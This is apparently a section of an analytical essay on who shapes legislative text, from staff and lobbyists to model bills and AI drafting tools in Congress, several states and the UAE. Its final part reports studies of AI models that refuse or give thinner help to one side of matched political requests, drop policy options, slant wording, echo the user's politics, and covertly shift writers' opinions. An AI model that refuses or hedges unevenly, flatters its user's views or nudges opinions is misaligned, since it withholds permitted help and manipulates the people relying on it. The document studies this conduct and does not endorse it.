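Departmental officials who are not drafters may shape policy even more. Page (2011), in *The civil servant as legislator*, examined four British bill teams, the groups of civil servants who develop a bill and help take it through Parliament. He found that these officials had crucial roles in starting policies and putting them on the political agenda, even helping to get them into a party's manifesto. Their role therefore went well beyond wording policies that others had settled. Because the study covers only four teams, it shows that officials can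 have this influence but not how often they do.

### What staff think constituents want

Even drafters who follow instructions faithfully depend on the people who give those instructions. In Congress, these people are mostly members' own staff and committee staff, who are supposed to know what the member wants and, often, what voters at home want.

Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, tested how well senior congressional staffers know their constituents' opinions. They asked 101 staffers, mainly chiefs of staff and legislative directors, to estimate constituents' support for policies on five issues, such as background checks for gun buyers and limits on carbon dioxide. They then compared the answers with estimates of opinion in each state or district from large public surveys.

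Staff systematically misjudged their constituents' views, usually thinking constituents were more conservative than they were. Staff who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information had more skewed perceptions. Staff also tended to assume that constituents agreed with them.

The link with interest groups could mean that groups give staff a distorted picture of the district, or that staff who already hold that picture turn to groups that agree with it. The survey also covered only a small share of senior staff, and it did not follow any bill through drafting. But legislative counsel are badly placed to catch the kind of error it found. If a staffer asks for a data-breach bill without a right to sue because "people back home hate lawsuits", counsel can explain what the omission does, but they have no reason to know that the claim is false.

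Lobbyists can be easier for counsel to work with than members or their staff. Counsel told Shobe that lobbyists often explain their policy goals more clearly, and that it had become much more common for them to bring a finished draft. Counsel will talk to a lobbyist only with a member's staffer present, so the staffer hears what the lobbyist wants but may not understand every clause of the draft.

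Federal agencies also write legislative text. Their officials give congressional staff confidential "technical drafting assistance", typically without review by the White House budget office, according to *Contextualizing Shadow Conversations*, Brudney's response to Christopher Walker's study of the practice. An agency that will enforce a law may know better than anyone which wording will work, but it also has an interest in how much discretion the wording gives it.

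### How researchers detect copied bills

Many interest groups publish or circulate model bills without waiting for a legislator to ask. These are ready-made texts that a legislator can introduce with a few local changes. The best-known source is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), in which conservative state legislators and businesses work together on model bills. Researchers find copies by comparing these texts with the bills legislators introduce.

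An imaginary model bill contains this sentence: "A company shall notify each affected customer within thirty days of discovering a breach." A legislator introduces it with "thirty" changed to "ninety". A computer can compare the two versions in several ways.

One method counts how often each word appears and ignores the order. It treats the counts as two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, and calculates their cosine similarity:

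cosine similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two counts for each word and adds the results. The denominator corrects for length, so the score runs from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (identical proportions of words). The two sentences score 15/16, or about 0.94.

A stricter method is to look for shared runs of words. A 14-word sentence contains 10 overlapping runs of five words. Changing one word in the middle breaks five of them, so the two versions still share half. Long shared runs are better evidence of copying than shared vocabulary, because any two bills about data breaches will use many of the same words.

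A third method, local alignment, tolerates small edits. It adds points for matching words, subtracts points for changes and gaps, and resets the running score to zero whenever it turns negative. With two points for a match and minus one for a changed word, our pair scores 25 out of a possible 28. The method finds the best-matching stretch, so it can detect one copied paragraph in a long, otherwise original bill.

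Burgess and colleagues (2016), in *The Legislative Influence Detector*, used local alignment to find shared text in state bills. Aligning every pair of documents would take too much computing, so they first used a search engine to pick out likely matches. They found 14,137 cases of text shared between model legislation and state bills, and 45,405 between one bill and another. On this evidence, other states' bills and interest groups are both major sources of text.

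Two texts with a high score can still differ in policy effect. In our example, changing one word triples the time that a company can wait before telling its customers. A copied provision can also score low if the drafter rewords it. The model sentence could become "Within 30 days after it discovers a breach, a company must notify every customer affected," which keeps the same policy but shares no run of five words with the original. An AI drafter can reword a whole bill this way in seconds, which may make text matching much less useful for tracing where new bills come from.

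Researchers also have to exclude text that bills share for reasons other than copying from a model. Many bills contain standard clauses, such as one preserving the rest of a law if a court strikes down part of it, and two bills may both take language from an older federal statute. Dates can rule out a model written after the bill, but an earlier date doesn't prove that a model was the source.

Scholars had often described policies as spreading from a pioneering state to its imitators. In *Interest Group Influence in Policy Diffusion Networks*, Garrett and Jansa (2015) compared state laws with one another and with interest groups' model legislation. They found that states that seemed to have copied each other could instead have drawn on the same model legislation.

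The largest count came from *Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), an investigation by journalists at USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity. It reported that over eight years state legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model legislation, and that more than 2,100 of them became law. These bills were about 1 percent of the nearly one million that the journalists compared with models. The count would miss a bill that took only one important clause from a model, or one that a drafter had thoroughly rewritten.

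About one in five of the copied bills passed. To learn whether copying helped them pass, we would need to compare them with original bills on the same subjects, from sponsors with similar influence. An interest group that supplies a text may also lobby for it, and the lobbying may affect passage more than the wording does.

### Do legislators copy because they lack staff?

In many states, legislators work part time, with short sessions and few aides. A finished bill saves them research as well as writing. If this is why they copy outside bills, legislatures with more staff and time should copy less.

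Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, found that legislators relied more on ALEC's models where they had less capacity to develop policy themselves. This fits the idea that ALEC offers a service as well as an ideology. Ideology still matters, since a liberal legislator with no staff has little use for most ALEC bills. Part-time legislatures are also common in conservative states, which makes it hard to separate the two explanations by studying one conservative group.

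*Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Jansa, Hansen and Gray, 2019) examined laws on several policies as they spread among the states. It found that less professional legislatures, meaning those with lower pay, shorter sessions and fewer staff, copied more of their text from other states. ALEC's politics cannot explain this result as easily, because the study looked at copying between legislatures.

Better-staffed legislatures might still look more original than they are. A professional drafting office rewrites borrowed text in its own style, updates the cross-references and removes words it considers unnecessary. These edits lower a similarity score even if the policy stays the same. Editing could therefore account for part of the measured difference between legislatures. Checking a sample of bills by hand for shared provisions, whatever their wording, would show how much.

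Congress does not fit the simple version of the claim well. It has far more staff than any state legislature, yet the people Shobe interviewed said that lobbyists had become more involved in drafting over the previous twenty years. His staffing figures suggest that this may have happened because Congress lost people who know what a bill should contain, a loss that more drafters would not make up for. Committee staff, who know more about the policies themselves, fell from 3,083 in 1990 to 2,237 in 2009, while the two drafting offices grew from 53 lawyers to 82 between 1991 and 2011.

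The evidence supports the claim reasonably well for state legislatures, if the claim covers knowledge and time as well as typing. An AI drafter would save a legislator most of the typing, but whether it reduced reliance on interest groups would depend on where its ideas and source material came from.

### Influence or convenience

Suppose a state legislator already wants companies to report data breaches within 30 days. An industry group gives her a model bill with that deadline and an exemption for any company that had encrypted the data. She introduces it unchanged. The model bill only saved her work on the deadline, because she would have asked any drafter for the same one. But if she had never thought about encryption and would have left the exemption out, the group has changed the policy.

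Text matching can show, across hundreds of thousands of bills, which wording matches, and may have come from, a model bill and which parts legislators changed. It cannot show what a sponsor would have introduced without the model bill, so it cannot distinguish cases where the model bill influenced the proposal from those where it was only a convenient source of wording.

An interviewer can ask a bill's sponsor whether she wanted a particular exemption. She may say that she wanted it all along, which could be true or could be an explanation she adopted after introducing the bill. Interviews about drafting also tend to be anonymous, so outsiders can seldom check an account against the bill it describes. Researchers can also reach the people who wrote the text more easily than the majority that passed it. Manning (2015) argues that the findings of Gluck and Bressman's survey do not overcome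 the old doubts about whether a legislature has a single intention behind its words.

The two methods would be more useful together. Researchers could ask sponsors what they want a bill to do before anyone drafts it, then compare their answers with the text they introduce. Clauses that the sponsor never requested, match an outside model bill and survive to enactment would be the most likely to reflect outside influence. If the sponsor removed the encryption exemption as soon as someone explained it, the model bill's author would have had access to the text but no power over the final policy.

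## How legislatures use AI to draft

A chatbot will write a new bill for anyone who asks, usually in less than a minute, whereas legislators can copy a model bill only after an interest group has written it. Legislatures vary widely in how much they rely on AI. In some, a few aides use chatbots. Others license a tool for a whole chamber, and a few governments are building systems that themselves propose changes to the law. In each case, the people who choose the system and the people who review its text have the best chance of shaping or correcting what it produces.

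### Legislators and aides with chatbots

In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed the first known AI-written law, according to *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025). Councillor Ramiro Rosário had asked ChatGPT for an ordinance to stop the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. He didn't tell his colleagues that ChatGPT had written it until after they approved it. They could still have read and amended it like any other proposal, and Sanders and Schneier doubt that knowing its origin would have changed the vote. This was one councillor's experiment, and it didn't lead to a permanent system for drafting laws with AI.

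By 2026 some American state legislators were using chatbots openly. South Dakota representative Kent Roe runs all his bill drafts through xAI's chatbot Grok, according to Hult (2026), in *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern*. Roe suggests asking the same question ten times and trusting the result if about nine answers agree. This should catch wrong answers that vary between attempts, but not a mistake the model makes every time.

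With Roe's help, another representative used Grok to fit a property-tax proposal into the state's existing tax law, and told a committee he was "astounded" by the result. The committee rejected the bill that morning.

In South Dakota, lawyers at the Legislative Research Council must review every bill before it can go on the session's list. The council's head, John McCullough, doubts that AI tools can reliably find conflicts with existing law. One tool cited a South Dakota law that did not exist. When he objected, it attributed the law to North Dakota, where it did not exist either.

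A chatbot can also suggest an option that a legislator would otherwise miss. McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws* that Monique Priestley, a Vermont representative, used language models to compare how states protect the data they hold. The comparison led her to a California law, and after contacting a digital rights group, she introduced a bill based on that law.

### Tools for a whole chamber or party

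Both chambers of the US Congress have approved Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work, and the House has also approved Claude, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). The House bought 6,000 licenses for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and about half were in use by August 2026. In June it gave all its staff access to a secure chatbot. The House Office of the Chief Administrative Officer's *Semiannual Report* (2026) lists a new class for staff called "AI and Legislative Writing".

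House administrators approve the tools, but each member's office decides how to use them. One Republican aide told The Washington Post that he uses Copilot to write amendments to spending bills. Under House guidance, staff may use AI to help write a bill but not to finalize it. An aide who reads an AI draft and changes nothing might satisfy that rule. Most of the staff interviewed did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case of either chamber disciplining someone for breaking them.

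Slow approvals may make this worse. Wilson, who trains congressional staff at the nonprofit POPVOX Foundation, told House appropriators that approval of a new tool can take more than a year and that staff are unsure what the House permits (*Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*).

Outsiders rarely see how much AI contributed to a bill. In June 2026 an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna accidentally pasted part of a chatbot's reply into the public summary of a defense bill amendment. Luna said that AI had written the summary but not the amendment. According to The Next Web, Politico reported that no bill voted on by either chamber had been found to be entirely AI-written. But a staffer told Politico that people who use AI tend not to talk about it, so some cases may have gone unnoticed.

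Party groups have built their own tools. In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, used a system nicknamed the "Byrd Bot" to help prepare a proposal for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026). Certain budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, but under the Byrd Rule each of their provisions must affect the budget. The system searches documents and generates text meant to comply with the rule. One aim, according to a summary of the plan quoted by Bloomberg Government, is to "preempt Democrat challenges".

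The Byrd Bot shows how a drafter can weaken someone else's negative agenda power. A provision that fails the Byrd Rule generally needs 60 votes to stay in the bill, so the minority party can often remove it. If the system can reword the provision to comply, the minority loses that chance. The Senate's parliamentarian still advises whether the new wording complies.

Britain's government has concentrated on research tools. In January 2025 it announced Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants, including one for researching existing law and one for searching past parliamentary debates. These two help officials prepare a bill, while specialist lawyers write its text. Italy's Chamber of Deputies went further in July 2025 and presented a tool to help members draft amendments.

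### Systems that propose changes to the law

In July 2025 Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, required all state agencies to use an AI system from Vulcan Technologies. The system scans regulations and official guidance for ways to simplify them and can generate new text with citations. McQue reports that Youngkin wanted to cut regulation by a third. He left office in January 2026, and his successor, Abigail Spanberger, can keep or drop the requirement.

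Vulcan's system deals with rules that agencies issue under powers the legislature gave them, so most of the changes it suggests do not need a legislative vote. An agency that adopts one changes the status quo. Legislators who object may then have to pass a bill to restore the old rule, and the chairs and leaders who control the agenda can block that bill. An AI drafter that works for the executive can therefore have more influence than one that writes bills, even if an official approves every change.

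The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan for using AI to draft laws. On April 14, 2025, its Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to lead the use of AI in drafting and updating legislation, according to *Smart Legislation with Human Oversight* (Al Ahdal, 2025). Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet approves first-of-its-kind AI regulatory ecosystem* describes a system that would map all national legislation, track its daily effects on people and the economy, and suggest changes. Akin's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* reports that officials projected the system could make lawmaking up to 70 percent faster.

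That figure is a forecast. A government white paper from January 2026, written with the AI company Presight and the consultancy PwC, set out the plan in more detail. On November 20, 2026, the Cabinet's secretary-general said that the government was still developing the system, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026). The AI adviser that the government launched for the Cabinet in September is a separate project.

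In the UAE, the Cabinet holds powers that other countries divide among institutions. It chose the AI system, will decide which of the system's suggestions to pursue, and initiates federal laws. The Federal National Council, the country's closest equivalent to a parliament, is largely advisory. Officials promise human oversight, but most of the people providing it will work for the system's operator.

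| Where | Who chose the AI system | Who reviews its text | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porto Alegre | One councillor | The council, which did not know its origin | A single experiment in 2023 |
| South Dakota | Individual legislators | The Legislative Research Council, for every bill | In use, with no formal council policy as of April |
| US House | Administrators approve tools and offices pick among them | The member's office, and legislative counsel if asked | Chatbot available to all staff since June |
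| Republican Study Committee | The group itself | Its members and staff, then the usual House and Senate process | Used for a budget proposal in January |
| Virginia | The governor | State agencies | Depends on the new governor |
| UAE | The Cabinet | Cabinet officials | Still in development in late November |

### The House drafting office under pressure

The US House Office of the Legislative Counsel has little say over which AI systems its clients use, but its lawyers often have to correct the results. The office's workload was growing well before chatbots became common. Burke testified in April 2025 that members introduced 6,536 bills in the 2015–2016 Congress and 10,564 in 2023–2024. Nearly four-fifths of this increase had occurred by the Congress that ended in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release.

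The office prepared almost three bills for every one that members introduced in 2023–2024. It also prepared 21,484 amendments, 46 percent more than eight years earlier. It had 68 lawyers in the second year of that Congress, so each lawyer prepared about three documents every two working days. These would have ranged from a single line to hundreds of pages.

In the first 60 days of the next Congress, in early 2025, the office received 5,623 requests, up 72 percent from 3,271 in the same period two years earlier. Burke did not attribute the rise to AI, and later figures suggest it did not last. In March 2026 testimony quoted by The Next Web, he said the office had received 23,239 requests in the first 13 months, only 5.7 percent more than in the same period of the previous Congress.

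If both sets of figures count requests in the same way, requests fell by about 6 percent, from 18,708 to 17,616, in the 11 months that remain after subtracting the first 60 days' requests from each total. Members may have asked for their bills earlier than usual.

AI may still be adding work even if the number of requests hasn't risen, because a request that comes with a bad draft can take longer to handle. Burke testified in March 2026 that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload" in the near term. He said that outside text, whether a person or a computer wrote it, often takes significantly longer to review and revise.

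A single unnamed person who has advised the office on technology made the stronger claim, widely repeated in August 2026, that the office spends more time fixing AI drafts than it would need to write the bills itself. Politico interviewed eight current and former officials for the story, but the office has not published records of how long its lawyers spend on each kind of draft.

Officials describe errors that make the claim plausible. AI drafts cite the wrong sections of existing law and can confuse a tax credit with a deduction or a grant. A draft might define a "state" as only the 50 states, which in our data-breach bill could leave customers in Washington, D.C., with no right to hear about a breach. A lawyer who finds such a definition has to ask whether the sponsor meant it.

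AI drafts save the office time only if few enough of them are bad. Suppose a lawyer needs four hours to write a certain kind of bill from scratch, two to review a good draft and seven to repair a bad one. The office loses time if more than two in five drafts are bad. Better models should reduce that share, so a finding from August 2026 may soon be out of date, but someone will still have to read each draft to find out whether it is good.

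Drafting legal text early can displace discussion of the policy, as the history of tax bills shows. Until the mid-1990s, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity*, members of the House tax-writing committee discussed a policy in ordinary language before anyone wrote the legal text. Ward Hussey, for decades the House's main tax drafter, then questioned staff about consequences and alternatives. The committee later began requiring legislative text before its markups, so drafting started earlier and more outsiders supplied proposals. Chatbots make it even easier to draft a bill without asking about consequences and alternatives, although an aide could also use one to raise those questions.

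The office has responded by hiring. In 2024 its then head, E. Wade Ballou, requested $15.3 million for the coming fiscal year (Ballou 2024, *Statement of E. Wade Ballou, Jr., Legislative Counsel*). A year later Burke requested $18.4 million. He planned to add 11 lawyers in fiscal 2025, compared with the typical four to six. Four of the 11 had worked there before and needed no training.

New lawyers do not help immediately, because the experts who train them also handle the hardest bills. Between 2018 and April 2025, the number of lawyers rose from 47 to 73, while their average experience fell from 15.5 years to 12.1. Their combined experience therefore grew by about 21 percent, while the number of bills introduced grew by 43 percent between the 2017–2018 and 2023–2024 Congresses.

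Burke also wanted a "floater team" of two or three lawyers who could move each week to whichever subject had the longest backlog. The "formatting only" track saves more expert time, and Burke presented it as a service for people who do not want legal review.

This track may suit an experienced committee lawyer, but it's riskier for an aide who can't tell whether an AI draft is sound. Using counsel was always optional, so the track doesn't remove a required safeguard. But it makes unchecked text harder to tell apart from a bill that counsel wrote, because both have the same professional layout.

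### Cheap drafts and scarce review

If AI makes drafts easier to produce while floor time and expert review stay scarce, power should shift towards the people who schedule votes and review text. Suppose members bring 100 drafts to a legislature that has enough lawyers to fully review 80 and enough floor time to vote on 10. AI then doubles the number of drafts, and nothing else changes.

| | Before AI | After AI |
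|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 100 | 200 |
| Share that lawyers fully review | 80% | 40% |
| Share that gets a floor vote | 10% | 5% |

The leaders who schedule votes could already turn away nine drafts in ten. Turning away 19 in 20 gives them more drafts to choose from, but House leaders may gain little because they could already write their own base text. The bigger change is in review, which most sponsors could once count on and most must now do without unless someone gives their bill priority.

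Who benefits from the shortage depends on whether review is compulsory. In South Dakota, where every bill must be reviewed, whoever decides the order of review gains influence as the queue grows. The council has the smallest state legislative staff in the country, according to McCullough, so delays there could stop a bill from being ready in time.

In the US House, a sponsor who cannot get a review can introduce the bill anyway. The shortage of expert review then helps whoever supplied the text, because fewer experts will question it. McQue reports a similar worry in Vermont, where Priestley fears that a lobbyist could hand an AI-written amendment to a committee chair, who might put it in a bill without any lawyer reading it. She knows of no case in which this has happened.

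There is little evidence yet that the scarcity argument describes the House. Requests to its drafting office have barely grown since chatbots became routine there. AI may be improving drafts that staff would have written anyway, or sponsors may be bypassing the office, but neither would show up in its count of requests.

AI could also make review faster. The House already has the Comparative Print Suite, a language-processing tool that shows how a bill would change existing law and returns an error when it cannot determine where a change belongs. A group at the drafting office is evaluating Copilot for legal research. The Congressional Research Service plans to test five AI models in fiscal 2027, according to FedScoop.

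Faster tools will not help if offices are slow to adopt or reluctant to trust them. Wilson told appropriators that the Research Service has tested AI on bill summaries for years and still has thousands of bills without summaries. She argued that demanding perfect accuracy would leave expensive tools unused. She may be right that occasional errors are tolerable in a summary, but a small error in a statute can deprive people of a benefit.

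Floor time will be harder to expand than review capacity. AI can help members read a bill faster, but they still have to debate and vote on it. If AI improves both drafting and checking, more bills will be ready for a vote, and the leaders who control the floor schedule will have more to choose from. Their power therefore seems likely to outlast any influence that reviewers gain from a shortage of lawyers.

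### More detailed laws and the executive

Sanders and Schneier expect AI to help legislatures as a whole by letting them take decisions back from the executive. When a law leaves a question open, an agency usually answers it. A legislature can leave the agency less discretion by answering the question itself, but then the legislature needs people who can write the details.

They argue that demand for detailed laws is growing. They cite a study of US laws from 1993 to 2014, which found that significant legislation was 65 percent more complex when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency. A Congress that distrusts the president has good reason to spell out what agencies must do. In 2024 the Supreme Court also ended the Chevron doctrine, under which courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so Congress now has to be more explicit about any power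 it wants an agency to have.

AI could help legislatures write details into a bill that they would otherwise leave to an agency. If our data-breach bill requires companies to notify customers "within a reasonable time", an agency would have to decide what that means. An aide with an AI drafter could instead specify 20 deadlines, one for each combination of five company sizes and four types of data, and check each against the laws of other states. Sanders and Schneier compare the effect on a legislative office to hiring several extra people.

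But members leave laws vague for political reasons too. Nearly all the drafters in Gluck and Bressman's survey named the need for consensus as a cause of ambiguity. AI can write 20 deadlines quickly, but a majority must still agree on them, and each one gives members something else to dispute. Sanders and Schneier acknowledge that legislators often prefer to let someone else make hard decisions.

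The executive branch is also using AI, so Congress may only be keeping pace. The Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that people familiar with House operations gave this as one reason the House adopted the tools so quickly. Agencies can use AI to find remaining gaps in a detailed law or to draft the text they offer to congressional staff.

Detailed laws also have more places to hide a favor. Sanders and Schneier warn that AI tools could find or create loopholes for private interests, as human lobbyists already do. Their *How AI Could Write Our Laws* (2023) uses the political scientist Amy McKay's term "microlegislation" for small provisions that serve narrow interests, sometimes in ways that are hard to notice. For example, one of the 20 deadlines might give a year to companies of a certain size that hold a certain kind of data, when only one firm fits that description.

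If reviewers have time to check 90 of a bill's 100 clauses, a clause chosen at random has a 10 percent chance of going unchecked. If AI helps double the bill's length and reviewers get no extra time, the chance rises to 55 percent. Someone hiding a favor can do better than chance by putting it where reviewers seldom look. AI could also help reviewers search for such clauses, but they would need to know what the sponsor intended before they could tell a favor from a reasonable exception.

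More detailed laws would therefore shift power to Congress only to the extent that members or their staff understand the details. If a lobbyist's AI drafter wrote the one-year deadline and nobody in Congress noticed it, the agency would lose the power to set that deadline, and the lobbyist's client would gain it.

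## What an AI drafter can and cannot withhold

A committee chair withholds a bill by not scheduling it. An AI drafter can withhold text by refusing a request or by leaving an option out of its answer. It can also slant its wording, and its suggestions may change what its user wants to say. Researchers have tested all four effects, mostly since 2025. Some of the experiments described here tested models directly, and others recruited members of the public. None used legislators, their aides or professional drafters as subjects, so applying the results to bills takes some guesswork.

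### Refusals and half-hearted help

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models matched requests about subjects on opposite sides of American politics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. They asked each model to argue both for and against each subject. Another model then scored how helpful each answer was and how evenly each pair of answers treated the two sides.

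| Model | Helpfulness | Even treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 87.6% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.3% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.8% | 40.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 71.5% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, a small open model | 51.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-14B after extra training | 95.1% | 61.5% |

A model can score low on helpfulness without refusing, by hedging or declining to commit to a position. In one pair of prompts, GPT-5.5 wrote a ten-part critique of Christianity but declined to write an equivalent attack on Islam and offered a narrower one. Partial help is harder for an aide to spot than a refusal, because an aide who gets a thin draft of a gun bill doesn't see the fuller draft that the same model would have written for the other side.

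The helpfulness score averages all the answers, so a model that hedges on everything can score the same as one that hedges on only one side. The requests were also for arguments, and a request to attack a religion probably triggers more caution than a request to amend the tax code. The last two rows of the table matter most for a legislature choosing a tool. Phan and colleagues got that improvement from about 1,000 training prompts, so a developer needs fairly little training data to change how evenly a model helps.

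Refusals differ widely between models. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested models on matched questions about international conflicts. Two models never refused one version of a question while answering the other, but another did so for 18 percent of pairs. Part of the difference may arise because models reject one version's premise as implausible, without favoring either country.

Some refusals have a clearer political source. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared otherwise identical requests about China, other countries and fictional places. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse those about China. A request's potential to help people organize affected refusals more than its criticism of the government did, and the models were more likely to refuse even when a request involved a peaceful pro-government rally.

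### Options that drop out

For *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), Peter, Simperl and Devlin collected 92,800 answers from 29 models to requests for the best solution to climate change. They compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions. The further training made renewable energy much more common in the answers and made political reforms and alternative economic systems much rarer.

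The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times as high for the larger models as for the smaller base versions. The increase in frequency is smaller than that. If a base model mentioned an option in 20 percent of its answers, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise the figure to about 92 percent, which is less than five times as often.

On poverty and homelessness, further-trained models likewise mentioned job retraining and universal basic income more often, and landlord reform and pension reform much less. By the same calculation, landlord reform would fall from 20 percent of answers to about 1 percent. The data-breach bill without a right to sue would be a legislative version of this.

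But Peter and colleagues asked for the best solution in one sentence, which leaves out nearly all the alternatives. A bill has room for more, though it may also specify only one way to collect a fine. When the researchers told models to brainstorm varied solutions first, the models included some of the options they had previously omitted.

A sponsor can ask another model for a second draft, but this helps only if the two models omit different things. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the similarity between different models' answers averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. The requests included mottos and product descriptions, which are very different from statutes. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found similar uniformity across 23 models and 13 languages.

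Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that two answers to the same request will look alike even if their ideas differ. Between 20 and 32 percent of answer pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8 for similarity, the threshold Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence. The pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so the objection explains only part of the similarity, but neither team had human answers for comparison. Changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers.

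*Can AI agents make law?* (2026), the legal example closest to drafting, had models from six families write constitutions for AI agents, and each family favored a different mix of clauses. Models may agree more on ordinary legislation, such as data-breach bills, because it has many more precedents to copy than a constitution for AI agents does.

Options can also disappear before drafting starts, when a model summarizes the source material. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) gave models 1,000 opinions to summarize on each of two policy questions. Every model represented the views of people who considered themselves in the minority less well than everyone else's. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) warns that a summary of a debate may underrepresent speakers because of when they spoke. An aide who drafts a bill from an AI summary of a hearing could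 therefore miss a witness's proposal.

### Slant in policy text

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, asked chatbots for thousands of policy recommendations on subjects such as Social Security and immigration. A separate model labeled most of each chatbot's recommendations left-leaning. The chatbots' phrasing was also closer to that of Democrats in Congress than to that of Republicans. As Rozado acknowledges, Democratic phrases such as "gun violence" may simply be more common in everyday English. The chatbots tested are also old by now.

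Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports on a study in which 10,007 people gave 180,126 ratings of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. A short instruction to be neutral significantly reduced the perceived slant, and whoever operates a drafting tool can add or remove such an instruction.

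A model's slant also depends on how a question is worded and who is asking. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (*Framing the Narrative*, 2026) asked ten models about ten contentious topics and changed only the politically loaded terms, for example from "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants". This reversed the side a model supported in 16.9 percent of comparisons for open-weight models and 4.2 percent for closed ones. When the researchers described the user as liberal or conservative, the models moved towards the user's side.

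For bill drafting, that is a reason to worry less about a fixed party bias and more about the model echoing the aide. A conservative aide who describes what the member wants will probably get a conservative draft. But Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found that congressional staff often misjudge their constituents' opinions. A model that adapts to the aide is unlikely to correct that mistake.

Most of this research examines the opinions or general advice that models give. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) criticizes earlier work for this and compares models' reasoning with the explanatory statements attached to real Romanian bills. Few studies have tested whether a model that gives left-leaning answers about immigration also writes different definitions into an immigration bill.

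### How suggestions change the writer

In an early experiment on this question, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to favor one side.

People whose assistant favored social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in its favor in their posts. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of them said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. The shift in attitude was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation in either direction. Only 10 percent of people who already agreed with the assistant noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those who disagreed.

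*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues on 2,582 people. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing, some with AI suggestions that favored it. Those who got suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. The shift appeared even among people who accepted none of the suggested words, and it was larger than the shift from reading the same arguments as a list.

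The other experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks beforehand and covered four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, and warning people about the bias made no difference. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to the Science News article *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The experiments measured only short-term change.

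The researchers in these studies deliberately biased the assistant, so their results show what an operator could do with a hidden instruction. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) used Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek without adding a bias. Across their studies, 2,939 people wrote political paragraphs with and without AI, and 11,091 others judged the paragraphs without knowing which were written with AI.

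Writers in the main study could edit the AI's paragraph until it matched their opinion, but they changed it only 23 percent of the time. Readers rated the AI-assisted writers' opinions as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. Most writers said they did not want this, but warnings did not make them edit more. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly help either.

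Distortion was smaller when the writer supplied more. It averaged 10.5 points when the model received only a number showing how strongly the writer agreed, and 4.8 points when it rewrote the writer's own paragraph. An aide who types one line about data breaches therefore probably leaves the model more room for distortion than one who supplies a page of policy decisions. Aides also have more reason to edit than paid volunteers do, because a member may have to defend the text in committee.

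*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people who write with inline suggestions spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more on judging and developing the assistant's. If aides do the same, they may catch a bad clause but become less likely to think of one that the draft leaves out.

### How far the comparison with a committee chair holds

A chair who holds back the data-breach bill keeps the fine at $30, but an AI drafter that refuses to write the bill has that effect only if the sponsor gives up. If the drafter writes the bill but omits a right for customers to sue, the bill may raise the fine, but it preserves the status quo on lawsuits. The sponsor may also consider the subject finished, which could keep the right to sue off the agenda for years.

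How much of an omission the AI drafter is responsible for depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose AI drafts omit the right to sue 90 percent of the time and human drafts 70 percent. For both kinds of draft, the aide then restores the right in 20 percent of cases, counsel in 10 percent of the rest and the committee in 25 percent of what remains. The right would be missing from 49 percent of bills that began as AI drafts and 38 percent of the others. The AI drafter accounts for the 11-point difference, which would be larger if working from an AI draft also made the aide less likely to think of including the right. None of the studies above measured these rates for actual bills.

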